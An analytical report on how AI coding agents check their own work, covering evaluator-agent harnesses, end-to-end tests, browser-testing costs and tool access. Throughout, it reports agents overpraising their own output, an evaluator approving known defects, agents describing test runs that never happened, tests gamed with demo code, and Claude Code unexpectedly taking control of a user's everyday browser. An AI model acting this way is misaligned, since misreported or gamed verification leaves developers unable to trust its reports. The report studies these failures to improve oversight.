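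According to Anthropic, the testing tools dramatically improved Claude's performance because it could find and fix bugs that weren't obvious from the code. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary and critique of the work, objects that Anthropic gives no figures and is promoting its own product. The process is also slow. According to PyPI's *autonomous coding*, a packaged version of the demo, each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes and the full list of features takes many hours.

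Puppeteer didn't show Claude the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that relied on those windows tended to have more bugs. The model, project and instructions were the same for these features as for the others. Alert windows may also be harder to program, but the pattern suggests that seeing the result helped Claude get the other features right.

The report is consistent with two explanations, that agents skip user-facing checks because their tools make those checks difficult and that they lack the disposition to run them. Claude got a browser and an instruction to use it at the same time, and Anthropic describes no run in which it had Puppeteer without the instruction. The feature list is a third possible cause, since it gave the agent a description of what each user expected to see.

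### The game that ignored its player

In March 2026, Anthropic published a second post on harness design, by Prithvi Rajasekaran. He had noticed that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. He therefore divided the work among three agents:

- The **planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
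- The **generator** builds the product one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviews its own work at the end of each.
- The **evaluator** clicks through the running application with Playwright. It also tests the API and the state of the database, and it fails the sprint if any of its scores falls below a fixed threshold.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the two agents negotiated until they agreed. The agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

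Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The times and costs in the table come from *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a commentary on the post.

| | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | The original request | 16 features in ten sprints |
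| Playing the game | Characters appear but ignore all input | The player can move and play |

The single agent's application looked roughly as Rajasekaran had expected. He could create characters and see them in the game, but nothing happened when he tried to play. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen indicated where. An agent had to press a key and watch the character to find this defect, because a screenshot would have looked fine.

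The three-agent version was playable, but Rajasekaran's character overlapped a platform after landing on it, and he got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

One game per method is very little evidence, and the harness cost about 22 times as much and ran 18 times as long. A single agent with the same budget, or with the planner's specification, might have fixed the controls too. The logs are more useful than comparing the finished games, because they show the evaluator using the application and reporting specific defects. The generator had reviewed each sprint before the evaluator saw it, so a general instruction to review its own work evidently wasn't enough to catch these defects.

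In early runs, the evaluator wasn't a good tester either. It found real problems, then concluded that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its prompt over several rounds. The final version still missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

The evaluator had a browser and its whole job was to test the application, so neither the effort of using tools nor a missing reminder explains these early failures well. It apparently needed better judgement about what to try and how seriously to take a defect, which fits the low detection rates Kong and colleagues found in their browser tests. Training might have made the evaluator lenient, but the post offers no evidence about that.

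### When a stronger model needs less checking

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. When he removed many parts at once, he couldn't reproduce the earlier quality or tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and with the new model he dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application at the end of a build.

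Opus 4.6 could often complete tasks on its own that had previously needed the evaluator, and for those tasks Rajasekaran considers the evaluator "unnecessary overhead". The evaluator still helped with tasks near the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. The decision model predicts this, because every check is worth less when a defect is less likely. But Rajasekaran doesn't report how many defects the evaluator found with each model, so the finding rests on his impression of the runs.

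He also used the simplified harness to build a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The generator had tested its work before handing it over, but the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In a second round, the evaluator found that the recording button changed state when clicked, which would have been enough to pass a test of the button alone, but that it captured no sound from the microphone.

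Claude can't hear, which made the evaluator less useful for judging the music itself. As with the alert windows, the user experiences something the agent can't observe with its tools, and telling the agent to test as a user would can't fix that.

### End-to-end tests first or the browser last

Anthropic's Claude Code team now recommends end-to-end tests above other kinds, and *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) advises developers who can focus on only one type to choose them. Osmani explains that a unit test can pass while the feature is broken, because the agent's work and the test may both reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

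An end-to-end test can also give the agent better information about a failure. In Osmani's example, a unit test of a checkout shows only a timeout after 30 seconds, while the end-to-end test shows that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded.

Osmani also recommends giving the agent a way to start, operate and inspect the running application, along with a "feature map". The map lists each feature from the user's point of view, how to reach it and what should happen. It resembles the feature list in Anthropic's 2025 harness, but the agent can keep using it after the first version is finished.

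He gives little evidence for these recommendations. He cites an internal Anthropic test in which a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 percentage points, but the task was to generate structured files, and the test did not evaluate end-to-end tests. He also calls end-to-end tests hard to fool, which is true only if they exercise the right product. The agents in the Fluent UI experiment passed their end-to-end tests with code that belonged to the demo.

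Osmani's advice is mostly about which tests deserve the most investment, so it conflicts little with Phoenix's decision to run browser tests last because they are slow. Osmani also warns that an agent runs slow tests less often and after larger batches of changes, which makes faults harder to locate. An agent may learn to rerun flaky tests instead of fixing the code. In *Agentic Verification* (2026), he suggests keeping only a small set of valuable end-to-end tests.

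Phoenix also uses the final browser pass to improve the earlier checks. If the agent finds an account switcher hidden behind another part of the page, it can add a component test for that fault. The next agent can then catch the fault without a browser session, but it still needs to open the page to find new ones.

Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, built an internal agent called the Verifier instead of maintaining an end-to-end test suite (Custer, 2026, *The bottleneck moved to verification. So we automated that too*). The Verifier deploys each change to a live environment, tries the affected behaviour, and posts logs, API responses and screenshots with the proposed change. The company built it because its engineers were spending significant time checking agents' work end to end by hand. The coding agents' own checks evidently hadn't been enough for the engineers to skip this step.

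### Minutes, tokens and dollars

In *Agentic Testing*, the workplace chat company Slack measured the cost of browser checks by agents in more than 200 runs. The agents worked through two flows in test versions of the product. In the shorter flow, which had 15 to 20 steps, they replied to a message in a thread. In the longer one, which had 25 to 30 steps, they searched for messages and checked the results.

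Slack compared three methods. In the first, the agent controlled Playwright through MCP, the standard for adding tools to agents. In the second, the agent ran Playwright commands in a shell. In the third, an agent wrote an ordinary test script, which then ran without a model deciding each click.

| Method | Average time | Failed runs, short flow | Failed runs, longer flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Playwright through MCP | 5–8 minutes | 0% | about 12% |
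| Agent using Playwright in a shell | 9–11 minutes | about 12% | about 20% |
| Test script written by an agent | about 3 minutes, including writing | about 8% | about 48% |

The agent-driven runs typically cost $15 to $30 each. Once an agent had written a script, running it took about 32 seconds for the short flow and 45 seconds for the longer one.

Most of the cost came from resending the growing conversation, including earlier page descriptions, at every turn. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MCP, the search flow took about 40 turns and 3.5 million tokens. With Claude Opus 4.6, the same flow used about 3.8 million tokens through MCP but 6 million through the shell, where the agent needed 85 turns because it used separate commands to click, wait and read the page.

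A $20 browser session is expensive for a small change. In the earlier example, a session run after a passing unit test finds a defect in 15 of 88 cases, so it pays for itself only if a shipped defect costs more than about $117. A script lowers this threshold to almost nothing for every run after the first, but someone has to make the script work. Slack's generated scripts for the longer flow typically completed 70% to 80% of the steps before failing.

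The failure rates are harder to interpret. Many failures in the shell runs came from signing in, page timing or unstable sessions, so they were probably false alarms. Slack didn't report planting defects for the agents to find, so the experiment measures how reliably the agents could complete a flow but gives little evidence of how many bugs they would catch.

EltexSoft's course for developers cites a benchmark with the opposite result to Slack's, in which the shell version of Playwright used 4.6 times fewer tokens than MCP. The shell version can save its description of the page to disk, which keeps the conversation short. That advantage shrinks if the agent keeps reading the saved descriptions back, which may have happened at Slack.

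Mangabo's *We Tried Different Ways to Give Claude Code Access* compares a tool that runs whole Playwright scripts with Claude Code's Chrome extension, where the model chooses each action separately. Checking the path from creating an account to publishing a document took 15 minutes with the scripts and 32 minutes with the extension. The extension was slightly faster for a tiny task, changing the page's styling without editing the code, because it had less to set up.

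Mangabo's typical day of building and testing the application used about 28 million tokens and cost $12.58, which is less than the cost of a single agent-driven run at Slack. Mangabo's cost per token was roughly a tenth of what Slack's figures imply. Its total includes text that the provider had cached, which is much cheaper to process again. Slack hadn't optimised its token use and lists caching as a possible saving. The cost that might discourage a browser check therefore depends heavily on how the harness handles repeated text.

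These figures support part of the tool-cost explanation, because a browser check by an agent takes minutes, while many unit tests take seconds. But the user spends that time and money, and Claude mentioned neither in the run of the Fluent UI experiment where it declined a browser check.

### Exit code 0 with no tests run

An easy check can look more informative than it is. Suppose the agent working on the web shop writes a test for SAVE10 but gives the file a name that the test runner doesn't recognise. The runner finds no tests and exits with code 0, which normally signals success. If the agent or the harness checks only the exit code, it will record a pass even though no test has run.

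Faultline's *Test command ran but zero tests were executed* lists a wrong filter and missing test files among the causes. It also states that most test runners exit with code 0 when no tests run, which is too broad. Pytest, the most widely used runner for Python, exits with a separate code when it finds no tests.

*Update functional test runner to return error code* (m3dwards, 2024) reports that the test runner for Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, could not find any tests after an update to the machines that ran them. The runner still exited silently with code 0, which signals success. The proposed fix makes it exit with code 1 when it finds no tests. People had set up that system, so the problem isn't specific to agents, but an agent that relies on the command's output is just as exposed to it.

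In *AI Coding Agent Says Tests Pass*, Mercer recommends asking an agent for the exact command, the exit code and the number of tests, and confirming that the intended tests ran. These details can be false. In *“Commit created” — but it isn’t*, Evdokimova (2026) found reports in public issue trackers of agents describing test runs that never happened. She works for a company that sells a coding agent, and such reports can't show how common the problem is. She advises rerunning the command or reading the tool's raw output, because output pasted into an agent's message may also be made up.

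Exit code 0 can also be accurate when the page lacks something the user needs. ConnectOnion's *A Session ID Is Not a Work Room* (2026) describes a first browser test of a chat application that could call Claude Code. The call ran for six seconds and returned the requested text, a "completed" status, exit code 0 and a valid session ID. But the page had no "Open Work Room" button, which the user needed to continue.

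The developers considered having the page construct the missing button from the tool's output. The screenshot would then have looked right, but the button would have relied on a guess at information that another part of the system should have supplied. An agent that checks only whether the button appears could accept that kind of repair. To test the repair, it would also have to click the button and use the work room.

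### What current agents can open

Several current products still leave it to the developer to connect a browser:

| Product | How the agent can open a page | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Playwright plugin or Chrome extension | The developer adds it |
| Gemini CLI | BrowserMCP or a Playwright skill | The developer adds it |
| Google Antigravity | Browser subagent | Built in |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A browser tool added through MCP | The developer adds it |
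| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Playwright | Already configured |
| Codex, with the tools in Bolin's example | A script run through the shell | The agent needs suitable software |

The entries for Google's products come from Google's *Automate UI Testing with Gemini CLI, BrowserMCP and Playwright*. A skill is a set of instructions an agent can load when needed, and a subagent is a second agent that the first can give part of a task.

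Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* tells developers using Claude Code to provide a browser or screenshot tool for interface work. It also suggests a standing instruction to run the tests and show the output before reporting a task complete. An agent could fully follow that instruction by running only unit tests. To make the agent test closer to the user-facing effect, the developer would also have to name the page or the user's action.

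Installing a tool isn't always enough. In *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), the developer had enabled the Playwright plugin and approved its browser actions in advance. cto4ai's *Antigravity Gets an A+ on My Browser QA Task* describes a user who couldn't get a browser skill working in any of three versions of Claude Code after a modest effort, then succeeded with Antigravity's built-in browser. Willison found it hard to test work in progress in the web version of Claude Code and worked around this by publishing it through GitHub Pages, a free web hosting service.

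Browser access also carries a security risk, because an agent connected to a developer's everyday browser can reach every site where the developer is logged in. iximiuz Labs' *Coding Agent with Browser Access* recommends running the agent in a disposable virtual machine and connecting it to a separate copy of Chrome. This protects the developer's accounts but takes more setup, and the agent may need a test account to get past the sign-in screen.

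These differences between products make it plausible that some everyday failures happen because the agent's tools make the user-facing effect hard to check. An agent that lacks a browser, permission to use one, or a way to sign in has a much harder task than one that can open the page with a single call. But the table doesn't show how often agents use a browser when they have one.

### A browser or an instruction to use it?

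Of these reports, Mangabo's has the clearest example of checking at the wrong level. Claude had built a program for writing and publishing documentation, but it had checked only the API endpoint and missed that the page had no way to publish. Mangabo found the defect by asking Claude to create a project in a browser, add pages, preview them and publish the result.

This shows that a browser check could find what the API check had missed. It doesn't show why Claude hadn't made that check earlier, because Mangabo had both supplied the browser and spelled out the user's path.

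Other teams changed the same two things together. Vibe Kanban's *Does Playwright MCP unlock autonomous QA* describes five hurdles to getting an agent to test a web application by itself. The developer gave the agent a reliable way to manage development servers, permission to use all its tools, and rules encouraging it to use the browser. The added rules suggest that access to the browser was not enough, although they may have been a precaution.

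In Tag1's *Code Is the Bridge*, the software architect Marco Molinari gave two Claude Code sessions the same model and the same request, to build a copy of the arcade game Breakout, but gave only one of them a browser. This is closer to a controlled comparison than most of the other reports. However, the session with the browser also had an extra paragraph in its standing instructions, so a difference between the sessions could come from the browser or from that reminder.

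One of Willison's experiences suggests the opposite. In June 2026, he gave Claude Code, running the Fable model, a screenshot of an unwanted horizontal scrollbar and asked it to look for the cause in the program's dependencies. He left his computer and returned to see Claude Code open his regular Firefox browser and go to the dialog with the scrollbar. He hadn't told it to use browser automation, and he had been fairly sure it couldn't control the mouse or keyboard.

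At least one recent model can therefore choose to look at the page without being told to, even when it has no convenient tool for doing so. That counts against the strong versions of both explanations, that agents never think of checking the page or that they always avoid the extra work. But the page was the obvious place to look because Willison had reported a visible fault and attached a picture of it. An agent that has just added a discount code and seen its tests pass has no such picture to prompt it.
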